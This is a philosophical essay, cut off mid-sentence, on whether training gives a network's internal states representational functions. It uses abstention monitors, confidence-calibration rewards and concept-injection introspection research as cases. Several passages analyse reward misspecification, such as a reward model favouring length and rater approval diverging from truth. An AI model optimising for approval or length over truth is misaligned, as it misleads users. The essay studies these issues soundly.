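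McNamara replies to Dretske by distinguishing two events. A system can acquire a state that already represents something, or a state it already has can begin to represent something. Engineers could therefore load a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular contents later, and those contents could then affect what the machine does. McNamara thinks this leaves room within Dretske's general approach for a modest version of the original ambition of artificial intelligence.

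Suppose an engineer installs a unit that responds to failed searches in the network that answers or abstains, but sets the unit's read-out weight to 0. Training then raises the weight to 4. The engineer supplied the unit, but it had no influence on abstaining until training. Dretske has little reason to object, since the rat also had C before its training began.

Training a unit differs from setting its weight by hand, even if the engineer can calculate in advance that training will bring the weight to 4. The trained weight depends on how well the unit's activity correlates with failed searches, while the hand-set weight depends on what the engineer believes about that correlation. An engineer who wrongly believes that a unit tracks failed searches can still set its weight to 4, but training would leave the weight near 0 because there would be no correlation to raise it.

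### The rat has a trainer too

The laboratory rat is a good test of the sceptic's worry because someone else chose its rewards. The experimenter decided that food would follow a press only while the light was on. If the experimenter had used a buzzer instead of the light, learning would have recruited a different state. If choosing the reward were enough to make a function derived, C's function would be derived, and Dretske would lose his main example of a function that doesn't come from anyone's purposes.

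An animal can also have a different function from the state inside it. Suppose a trainer wants to find landmines and gives a rat food for scratching the ground wherever it smells TNT. The trainer uses the rat to find mines, so the rat as a whole has that derived function. Learning has recruited a brain state that correlates with the smell of TNT. One day the rat scratches above a scrap of explosive left by an old shell. The trainer digs and finds no mine, but it would be odd to say that the rat's brain state was wrong, because there was TNT in the ground. The trainer's purpose explains why the training took place, but the state's function depends on what the training rewarded.

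The comparison is weak in one respect, because the rat liked food before it met the trainer, whereas nothing was a reward for the network until developers defined one. This difference may bear on whether the network has desires, but it is less clear that it matters to indicator functions. Suppose breeders produced rats that craved a bitter powder, so that laboratories could save money on food. People would then be responsible for the craving as well as the task, yet an internal state of such a rat would still control its lever-pressing because of what that state correlates with. Only someone who thinks a function must serve the learner's own good would treat this rat differently from the ordinary one, and Dretske's account of recruitment doesn't include that requirement.

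### Two routes from training to function

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend at length the view that training can give functions to a network's states. They ask whether the activations inside a language model can be about anything beyond text or have only the meaning that human readers project onto them. The published version (2026) sets two conditions. A state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. These conditions are close to those of the recruitment test.

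They think language models meet the informational condition because people write the training text, and what people write depends on the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, for example, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A model is connected to uranium through people in a similar way.

The condition about history is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and that this alone gives it no standard for being right about the world. They find such a standard in fine-tuning on human preferences. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Since the scores depend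 partly on whether the answers are true, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. A false answer is then a failure even if it is plausible text.

They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules. Legal moves depend on the board, so tracking it reduces the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the researchers looked for a representation of the board by training a probe, a separate classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe's error rate was only 1.7%, so the activations carry the information, but the model might not use it. Researchers can check by changing the activations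 that seem to encode a square and seeing whether the predicted moves change to match. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such research has found board positions encoded in ways that affect the output.

A monitor could also get its function from pretraining. A unit that makes the model less confident after a failed search reduces the loss on ordinary text, as the example with 1,000 plausible names showed. If training strengthens the unit's read-out for that reason, the unit has a learned function before anyone fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know".

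### Who judges success?

Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to the objection that the meaning of a model's states depends on people. They distinguish how a state came to have its meaning from whether it needs an interpreter to have it. Human writers and raters may have shaped a model's states, much as other people shape a person's thoughts about uranium, but those states can still be about uranium when no one is reading the output.

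Another of the paper's arguments helps much less. The paper suggests that a language model has undergone at least as much selection as other human artefacts, because developers make so many choices in designing it. But an engineer who tries several metal strips and keeps the best one is also selecting, and the strip's function is still derived. If the developers' choices were the only selection involved, the sceptic would be right. The paper also suggests that on some theories, including Shea's, learning is enough without selection, which is more useful here.

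In a comment on the Coelho Mollo and Millière post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a device that holds a quantity such as temperature or speed at a set value. People tune a controller until it works, and in both cases people judge whether the system succeeds. Kryszak wonders why it should matter that people understand the controller almost completely but shape the model more or less haphazardly.

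On Dretske's account, the difference matters because someone who understands the signal makes the connection in only one case. A technician who strengthens a controller's response to a signal knows what the signal indicates. But some controllers tune themselves by trying different settings and keeping those that work. If such a controller came to rely on one sensor rather than another because that sensor's signal went with better results, it would pass the recruitment test. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the test, but the result seems acceptable as long as a learned function doesn't require a mind.

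What people want can also differ from what training reinforces. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adopts Shea's view that an outcome of a behavior counts as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the disposition to behave that way. Suppose developers want true answers, but their reward model gives higher scores to longer ones. Training may then strengthen a unit that is active when an answer is still short and makes the model keep writing. The unit's influence is due to its correlation with shortness, so on this view its function is to indicate shortness. No one intended this, and the developers would probably remove the unit if they knew about it. Its function is hard to explain on a theory that derives every function in a network from its developers' aims.

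### Does training select for truth or for approval?

Some critics accept that training can confer functions but deny that they are the functions Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that current language models have difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that features of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of the model's output.

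The gradient formula partly supports this. In the earlier example, answering earned −1 whenever the search had failed. Suppose instead that human raters decide the reward, and they approve a fifth of the wrong answers because they share the mistake. The covariance part of the gradient then falls from 0.10 to 0.08 for the original monitor. It is 0.096 for a unit that tracks the raters' judgement as closely as the monitor tracks failure, so training strengthens that unit a fifth faster than the monitor.

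The monitor of failed searches still passes the recruitment test, because raters reject answers mainly for being wrong, and so the monitor's correlation with failure accounts for most of its correlation with their judgement. The example shows that whenever people decide the reward, it matches their beliefs more closely than it matches the truth. Some rewards don't depend on what a rater believes about the particular answer. For instance, when a model writes a computer program, developers can run the program and reward the model if the output is right. The paper's conclusion is therefore more convincing for fine-tuning on human ratings than for this kind of training.

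Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects more broadly that theories that base content on selection lose their explanatory force when philosophers apply them to systems selected for producing adequate language. These theories became credible by explaining animals without language, whose internal states had to help them feed and flee. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry, but a language model may get a low loss for a fluent but false sentence. This is a serious problem for claims about pretraining in general, but less so where training penalises wrong answers however fluent they are, as in the monitor example.

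Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the right theory of content for networks may be quite different from theories made for animals. They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. A monitor's function may be to indicate some mixture of obscurity, conflicting names and a weak search result, because that mixture happened to predict the reward best. "Failed search" would then be only our closest description of what it indicates.

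### Functions from deployment

An alternative is to look at what people use the network for. Defenders of derived functions first have to explain how a part that nobody designed could have one. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. The engineer who uses a metal strip believes that it bends as the room warms, but nobody has such a belief about the unit U. If Hurshman is right and all functions are derived, U has no function, so its activity during successful searches is never a mistake.

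*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports Hurshman's argument and tries to answer it. Etiological functions are those that depend on a thing's causal history, as learned and evolved functions do. On the abstract's account, a whole system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

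On the deployment account, a component can have a function even if no one knows about the component. The abstract compares this with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals help it survive by forming the plates, so forming them is the minerals' function. Similarly, U would have the function of indicating failed searches if that is how it helps the chatbot answer questions reliably.

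According to the abstract, a theory of functions in AI systems must distinguish malfunction from merely having a different effect, allow for misrepresentation, and identify functions that help to explain what researchers want to explain. On this account, training history can meet the first two requirements. The abstract's objection to relying on training history is that researchers who study a model's internal workings usually want to predict its failures and make it serve people better in the tasks they now use it for, and what training once stabilised may have little to do with those tasks.

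This is a good answer to Hurshman, since people often assign a job to a whole system without knowing what its parts do. A cook can rely on yeast to make bread rise without having heard of carbon dioxide. The argument from researchers' interests is weaker. A researcher can measure how well a monitor suits its present task without calling anything its function. When the monitor suits the task badly, its training often explains why.

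Dretske wanted functions to help explain minds, which deployment functions, like other derived functions, can't do. The abstract's argument doesn't depend on their doing so, because it is about what the parts of AI systems represent. But deployment functions don't help determine whether a network has contents of its own, independent of anyone's plans for it.

### A monitor that changes jobs

The two approaches usually agree while people use a network for what its developers trained it to do. Suppose that developers fine-tune a network to abstain when its search for an author's name fails, with human raters judging its answers. They then freeze its weights and give a copy to a library. The library's staff want to find neglected novels, so they enter thousands of titles and list those for which the network writes "I don't know". They do not care whether the network knows any authors. They are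 using its monitor to detect obscure books, although they do not know that the monitor exists.

The table compares the verdicts on three occasions when the monitor is active in the library. It assumes that the developers' training, as Coelho Mollo and Millière understand it, gave the monitor the function of indicating failed searches.

| Occasion | Function from training: failed search | ICML paper's view: people would reject the answer | Function from the library's use: obscure novel |
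| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The novel is famous, but the search failed | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| The novel is obscure, but the search succeeded | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| The novel is famous and the search found its true author, but most people credit someone else | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |

If Hurshman's argument is right, the last column would be empty, because the library staff have no beliefs about the monitor. The argument would still leave open whether training had given the monitor a function.

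The choice of function also changes how reliable the monitor is. Suppose the staff enter the titles of 500 obscure novels and 500 famous ones, and the search fails on 475 of the obscure novels and 25 of the famous ones. The monitor is again active on 90% of failed searches and 10% of successful ones. With the same activations, it is wrong on 100 titles if its function is to indicate failed searches, and on about 140 if its function is to indicate obscure novels.

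The deployment account may not give a single answer here, because it counts both what people design a system to do and what they use it for. The developers designed this network to answer questions, so the network in the library could have two deployment functions. Its monitor would then be both correct and mistaken about a famous novel whose author it failed to find. Both can be true because the monitor can do one job well and another badly. But we have to say whose purposes we mean before we can say that the monitor is wrong. If another copy of the network helps a novelist invent authors for imaginary books, the same monitor will have yet another function there, or none.

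The function from training is the same in every copy and doesn't lapse when the library closes. It also explains why the list leaves out most of the obscure novels whose authors the network knows. Training strengthened the monitor's read-out for indicating failed searches, not obscurity. The staff have good reason to call these omissions errors, because they want their list to be complete. That judgement is about how well the network serves the library, and it is compatible with the monitor having done what it learned to do, as the rat did when it scratched above the scrap of TNT.

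The library could make the two functions match by training its copy further and rewarding it for abstaining on obscure novels, whether or not the search succeeds. At first the monitor would keep most of its influence, because failed searches and obscurity usually occur together. But further training would either favour a unit that tracked obscurity directly or change what the monitor responds to. The staff's purpose would then have affected what the network learned, which it could not do while they were only using the network.

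## Has training been seen to recruit or build a monitor?

The monitor c that makes a network abstain is hypothetical, but researchers have found similar features in real networks and have trained other networks to develop them. To show that training recruited such a feature, they would have to change its activity and see whether the output changes, then repeat the test on the network from before training, where changing the feature should have little or no effect. They would also have to show that training recruited the feature because it correlates with some condition.

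### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, contains something very like the hypothetical monitor. Each model has a base version, which has only been pretrained, and a chat version, which Google also fine-tuned for conversation. The researchers took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

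They then applied sparse autoencoders to the base model's activity at the last token of each name and compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. One feature was active almost only on known names of all four kinds, and another almost only on unknown names. The second feature responded to invented titles such as "20 Angry Men", and it was also more active on songs released after the model's training data ended.

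To test the read-out, they asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown names and added the unknown-name feature's vector to its activations. The smallest model then refused almost every question, far more often than when they added random features. But the added vector was about twice the size of the model's own activations at that point, so this result is weak evidence of the feature's normal influence. In a more informative test, they altered the chat model's weights so that no layer could write the feature, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

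Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed the feature. This is reasonable because the autoencoders learned the feature from the base model, and Google's fine-tuning data included examples that encouraged refusals. But all the refusal experiments used the chat version. If adding the vector also made the base version say it lacked information, the read-out would have come from pretraining.

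It is also unclear how the feature leads to refusal. Some of Gemma's attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words, retrieve facts about a name. In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the unknown-name vector made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous. The vector may therefore have made retrieval fail, and some other monitor may have detected the failure. In that case the refusals were responses to an accurate signal, because the model had lost access to the answer.

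The feature clearly meets the first condition of the recruitment test, because the researchers defined "unknown" by the model's own failures. It presumably also correlates with obscurity. The evidence for the other two conditions is indirect.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related circuit. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in text formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Claude answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about the unknown "Michael Batkin". Boosting the familiarity features in the Batkin question makes it name a sport seemingly at random. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question is not enough to make Claude refuse, although it is in Gemma.

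Without the conversation format, Claude completes a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". This suggests that fine-tuning created at least the link between the format and refusal, but it doesn't show how the familiarity features became connected to refusal.

The circuit can also fail, as when Claude was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named a famous paper by other people. The familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. The features were right about Karpathy if their function is to indicate a familiar name, but they misrepresented if it is to indicate that Claude has the answer. Fine-tuning that penalised wrong answers would have strengthened their read-out because Claude usually has the answer when a name is familiar, so this is the same problem as with the obscure novels.

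### A read-out tested before and after fine-tuning

Researchers have made the missing comparison between base and fine-tuned models for a different behaviour, called backtracking. Reasoning models often backtrack by stopping partway through a problem, writing "Wait" and trying another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a larger model.

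Both the base and the fine-tuned model read the same 300 pieces of reasoning. Subtracting each model's overall average activation from its average shortly before a backtrack gave a vector for that model. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Adding either vector to the fine-tuned model made it backtrack much more often, but adding either one to the base model had no such effect.

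This is good evidence that fine-tuning gave an existing direction in the network's activity a new influence on backtracking. The vector did not simply make the word "wait" more probable, so its influence seems to pass through later processing. Random noise also increased backtracking, but much less than the vector did.

However, nobody knows what the direction indicates. It is active through much of the text, often without backtracking, and it is often absent when backtracking occurs. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that the model combines. It might track errors in the reasoning, which would make it useful for deciding when to try again, but it could equally track something about the wording. The experiment therefore supports the second condition of the recruitment test better than Ferrando and colleagues' experiment does, but it supports the first much less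 well, because we can't ask whether a correlation explains the new read-out without knowing what the direction correlates with.

### Confidence and abstaining

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested a read-out much closer to the one in the worked example. They gave four language models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four possible answers each, and recorded each model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The models abstained more often when their confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstaining about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the subject and wording of the question, which makes it less likely that the models were only responding to the kind of question.

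The researchers next altered the activations of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activations on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, all answered correctly. Adding this vector made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. The change was at most 6% of the activations' size, so the model stayed much closer to normal operation than in the test on Gemma 2.

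The way Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions weakens the result a little. They ranked questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the high group and 0.27 in the low group, so part of the vector may represent a tendency to abstain. Adding the vector could then have changed the output directly, without going through a monitor. The experiment also doesn't show how the read-out arose, because the researchers didn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself.

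### Networks that learned to bet on their own answers

Researchers can observe recruitment more completely in much smaller networks, because they design every connection. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) simulated experiments in which people bet on whether their own answers were right. In each simulation, one network did a task, and a second network attached to it bet high or low on whether the first network's answer was right.

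In two of the three simulations, the first network had to reproduce its input as its output. Units called comparators subtracted one from the other through fixed connections, so their activity measured the network's error. The second network learned to use this activity to place a high or low bet. In training, the target was a high bet after a correct answer and a low bet after a wrong one.

The designers built the monitor here, but training connected it to the bets, as in the case of the engineer who installs a unit with a read-out of 0 and leaves training to raise it. The second network gets all its information from the comparators, so any betting skill must come from them. Training changed the read-out as it did because the comparators correlate with errors and the teacher's bets depended on whether the answers were right.

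The second simulation tested whether the betting would transfer to a new task. The researchers trained the betting on random patterns, then fixed the second network's weights, reset the first network and trained it on strings of letters. The second network still bet high more often when the first network was right. After a short period of training, the first network got 72% of its answers right, and the second network bet high on 51% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After longer training, the first network got 98% right, and the second network bet high on 65% of the right answers and 25% of the few wrong ones.

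Even after the longer training, only 65% of bets were good, whereas betting high every time would have made 98% good. The likely reason is that errors were common during the training on random patterns, so low bets were worth making more often then.

In the third simulation, a card game, both networks learned at the same time. There were no comparators, so the second network had to build its own monitor from the first network's hidden activations. It learned to bet high when the chosen card would bring a reward. But some decks were better than others, so a unit that detected good decks would have been as useful as one that tracked the first network's accuracy. Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the second network did not represent accuracy.

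### Networks that predict their own activations

A loss can also target the network's internal state directly. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. They added extra outputs that had to predict some of the network's own hidden activations. The total loss was

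w₁ × (classification loss) + (w₂/n) × (â − a)²,

where a is the list of n activations, â is the network's prediction of them, the squared term adds up the squared differences, and w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the two tasks.

The networks became simpler by two measures. The weights in the final layer varied less, and an estimate of the effective number of parameters fell. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, though it improved a little for film reviews. The researchers removed the extra outputs before measuring complexity, so the change was in the rest of the network.

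Premakumar and colleagues' explanation is that training can reduce the squared difference between an activation and its prediction by changing either one. If an activation is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.2, training can raise the prediction, lower the activation or do both. In the extreme case, every hidden activation would be 0.5 whatever the input, and the network could predict them all perfectly. Those predictions would carry no information in Dretske's sense, because the activations were certain in advance. A low prediction error is therefore not enough to show that the network has a monitor.

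Predicting activations was also easy in the digit network, which had a single hidden layer. The final layer received the activations it had to predict as input, so it could copy them. The classification outputs did not depend on these predictions.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a more demanding target. Its network learns to predict how altering part of its internal structure would affect its performance, which requires more than copying an activation. Training could change this target too, by making the network less sensitive to such alterations and so making the prediction easier.

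### Rewarding accurate confidence

The largest body of evidence on building monitors now comes from reinforcement learning. Developers ask a language model to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer, and they reward it for accuracy and for realistic confidence. In the method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

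p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected score is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p, its chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.09 if it states 0.3, and −0.27 if it states 0.9. Since p² increases with p, the model also can't gain by deliberately giving a bad answer and reporting low confidence in it.

If the model's stated confidence q depends on a monitor through a read-out, the gradient is the same as for the squared loss in the earlier example, except that y now marks right answers. The read-out changes in proportion to the covariance between the monitor and being right, plus a term for any gap between average confidence and average accuracy. The second term can produce an impressive calibration result without recruiting a monitor, because a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 0.62 has an average confidence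 equal to its accuracy.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. This error was 0.37 for the model trained only to answer correctly and 0.03 for the model trained with the new reward. Both models answered just over 60% of the questions correctly.

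The average squared error of the stated confidence fell from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that is right 62.1% of the time can get this error down to 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235, even if its confidence is unrelated to whether each answer is right. So most of the improvement could have come from lowering confidence on all answers, and only the last 0.025 required the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

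The same pattern appears in the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half and 0.5 being chance. This probability was 0.50 for the model trained only on correctness and 0.69 for the other, whose stated confidence was moderately correlated with correctness.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones may stay moderate. Models trained in this way keep stating a few high values, and they rarely give a wrong answer a low confidence that training could reward. Such a model reduces its average penalty without learning which of its answers are wrong. Fine-tuning on examples beforehand roughly doubled the number of different values per question and helped the model separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond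 Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes the difficulty to stating confidence as a written number. The model samples the number as text, so the reward can only reach the network through the numbers it happens to write. Gradient descent can instead adjust a read-out directly, as in the worked example.

### What does the confidence track?

Even if a model's confidence clearly correlates with correct answers, the correlation might not come from monitoring. In Damani and colleagues' version of HotpotQA, a third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. If the model's accuracy in these groups were 90%, 60% and 36% (62% on average), it could report the matching figure as its confidence just by detecting how many paragraphs were missing from the text, without monitoring its own search. Its squared error would then be 0.19, better than the trained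 model's 0.21.

The results on other tasks make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. On six other sets of questions, from school mathematics to trivia, the trained model still gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 68% of the time, compared with 54% for the base model. The researchers also trained a separate copy of the base model to judge answers by reading them. It scored 66% on HotpotQA, close to the self-reporting model's 69%, but only 58% on the other tasks. The self-reporting model may do better because it can use the internal states that produced its answer. Damani and colleagues offer this as one of three hypotheses and do not test it by changing those states.

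Later methods vary what the model reports. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and *CALIBER* (2026) has it state its confidence both before and after reasoning. *CALIBER*'s design could help identify a monitor. Confidence stated before the reasoning can't depend on how the reasoning went, so if the later confidence is more accurate, the improvement must come from the reasoning or from the states that accompany it.

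*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looked inside a model before and after such training. The reward was 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' formula multiplied out. The calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the squared error from 0.504 to 0.166. At an accuracy of 35.8%, confidence unrelated to correctness would give a squared error of at least 0.23, so the model must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

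Training changed the model's output probabilities mainly at the digit where the model states its confidence, while the arrangement of its internal activations there stayed almost the same in every layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model already had a weak signal of confidence and that training sharpened that signal's effect on the output. This is what recruitment would look like, and it fits the evidence that short reinforcement learning mostly uses existing features. They also altered the internal state at a single token to see what depended on it, but they describe those results as only suggestive. We know that the signal and the report became better aligned, but we don't know whether the signal produces the report.

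Agents that carry out long tasks may need more than a better read-out of one existing signal to predict whether they will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained language models to state how likely they were to succeed in three simulated environments. The probability that a model gave higher confidence to a success than to a failure rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in the first, from 0.578 to 0.722 in the second and from 0.462 to 0.850 in the third. Before training, the model's uncertainty about its next words predicted success better than its stated confidence did, but after training the stated confidence was the better predictor in all three environments. If training had only connected the stated confidence to that uncertainty, the stated confidence should not have become the better predictor.

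Training may have drawn on other signals that were already present. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that measures based on internal activations predicted an agent's success better than its output probabilities did in all nine combinations of model and environment. But an outside observer made these predictions, so they don't show that the agent itself used the activations this way.

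A more direct test of recruitment would start from a trained model and add only the reward for realistic confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) includes comparison models trained this way, with 120 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning followed by 80 steps with only the squared-error reward. Researchers could find an indicator at step 120 and test its effect on stated confidence at that step and again at step 200. They could also train a second copy with the rewards for right and wrong answers shuffled between questions, which could still learn to lower its average confidence. If the indicator gained a read-out only in the copy with unshuffled rewards, its correlation with right answers would explain the difference.

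### Matching a condition and steering behaviour

All these confidence rewards depend on the model's report matching some target. In the worked example, the monitor instead increased reward by making the network abstain when its answer would have been wrong. Dretske's example also rewards behavior, since the rat gets food for pressing the lever, not for reporting the light.

Dretske's account can cover both. Writing "0.3" is behaviour, just as pressing a lever is, and an internal state can come to cause it because the state correlates with wrong answers. On his account, the state acquires the function, not the written number. The main difference is in how training selects the state. A reward for matching favours states that correlate with the target the developers chose, while a reward for steering favours states that correlate with whatever makes the behaviour successful.

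The target in confidence training is whether the answer is right, which depends on the world as well as the network. Only the self-modelling networks had to match an internal state itself, and they fit Dretske's account least well. Their extra outputs count as behaviour only in a weak sense. In the digit network, the state that drives each prediction can also be the same activation it predicts, and a state that is merely copied is a poor example of an indicator.

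A second experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to steering. They trained a model to write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The reward for a right answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without it and 0 with it. The marker therefore lowers the reward by 1.5 if the answer is right and raises it by 2 if the answer is wrong, so writing it increases the expected reward when the chance of a wrong answer is above 1.5/3.5, or about 43%.

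With this training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. The training also changed the later layers much more than the confidence training did, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the model built a new internal state for producing the marker. The comparison of layers is evidence that training built such a state, but it doesn't show which condition the state tracks or whether the marker depends on it.

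Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% with training, but this seems to be because the model finished more of its answers. The share of responses that ended with a proper answer line, which was required to be counted as correct, rose from 59% to almost 100%. Among those responses, accuracy was about 30% before training and 28.5% after. The marker comes before the answer, so it could have improved the reasoning that followed, but the reward probably strengthened it because it matched errors, not because it prevented them.

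The marker and the stated confidence improved answers when Guo and colleagues connected them to a program that looks up documents. When the model searched based on its stated confidence, it got 41.6% of its answers exactly right, compared with 28.4% for a system that always searched. But the training rewards did not depend on any search. People found this use for the signal after training, as with the library's use of the network that outputs "I don't know".

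Backtracking is a better candidate for a case where training strengthens a signal because of the behavior it causes. If reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, a state that correlates with mistakes could gain influence because starting again often corrects them. However, the model that Ward and colleagues studied was fine-tuned on text in which a larger model had already backtracked. Fine-tuning could have connected the state to backtracking because the state was active at points in the text where the larger model backtracked, whether or not backtracking helped.

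## What if a monitor appears that training never rewarded?

Some language models can report that a researcher has altered their activations, although nobody trained them to do so. Dretske held that a state gets its function from the learning that connected it to behaviour. If he is right, it is hard to see how anything in these models could have the function of detecting such alterations.

### Concept injection

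In concept injection, a researcher adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and tests whether the model reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) made a vector for bread by recording a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations after the same request about other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

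With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose right answer was no.

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective awareness only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The influence must also be internal, which rules out a model inferring its state from what it has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. A vector for love might make a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", but this would only turn the state into a word. Answering "yes" to a question about injected thoughts seems to require more, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes".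 Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence that the last criterion is met.

A model may also carry information about an injection without that information appearing in its answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the start of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection, so it had to rely on stored results of its earlier processing. The average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

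The researchers also applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. After an injection, "yes" became very probable near layer 60 of 64, then much less probable in the last few layers. The document's effect varied between models, however. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

### Carriers and gates

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected 38% of the injections on average, with no false alarms, but the rate for individual concepts ranged from 0% for silk to 100% for garlic.

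The researchers found two kinds of feature that matter. "Evidence carriers", which are most common just after the injected layer, become more active as an injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to only some concept vectors. Some concern a particular subject, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to interjections. The carriers suppress "gates", features in later layers that make the answer "No" more probable. The most important gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it.

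Changing the gates' activity changed how often the model reported an injected thought. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the highest-ranked gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates the activity typical of an injection without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect a thought on up to 25% of trials. Resetting the carriers to normal roughly doubled the main gate's activity. The carriers and gates therefore work together as a monitor with a read-out, although no small group of carriers is necessary. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

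### When the monitor appears

The base version of Gemma reported detecting a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Its main gate also responded much more weakly to injections. Lindsey likewise found no base model that could tell injection trials from controls.

Macar and colleagues tested which stage of training produces the ability to detect injections, using OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model claimed to detect a thought 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), when the model made the claim 9.8 points more often with an injection.

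DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is

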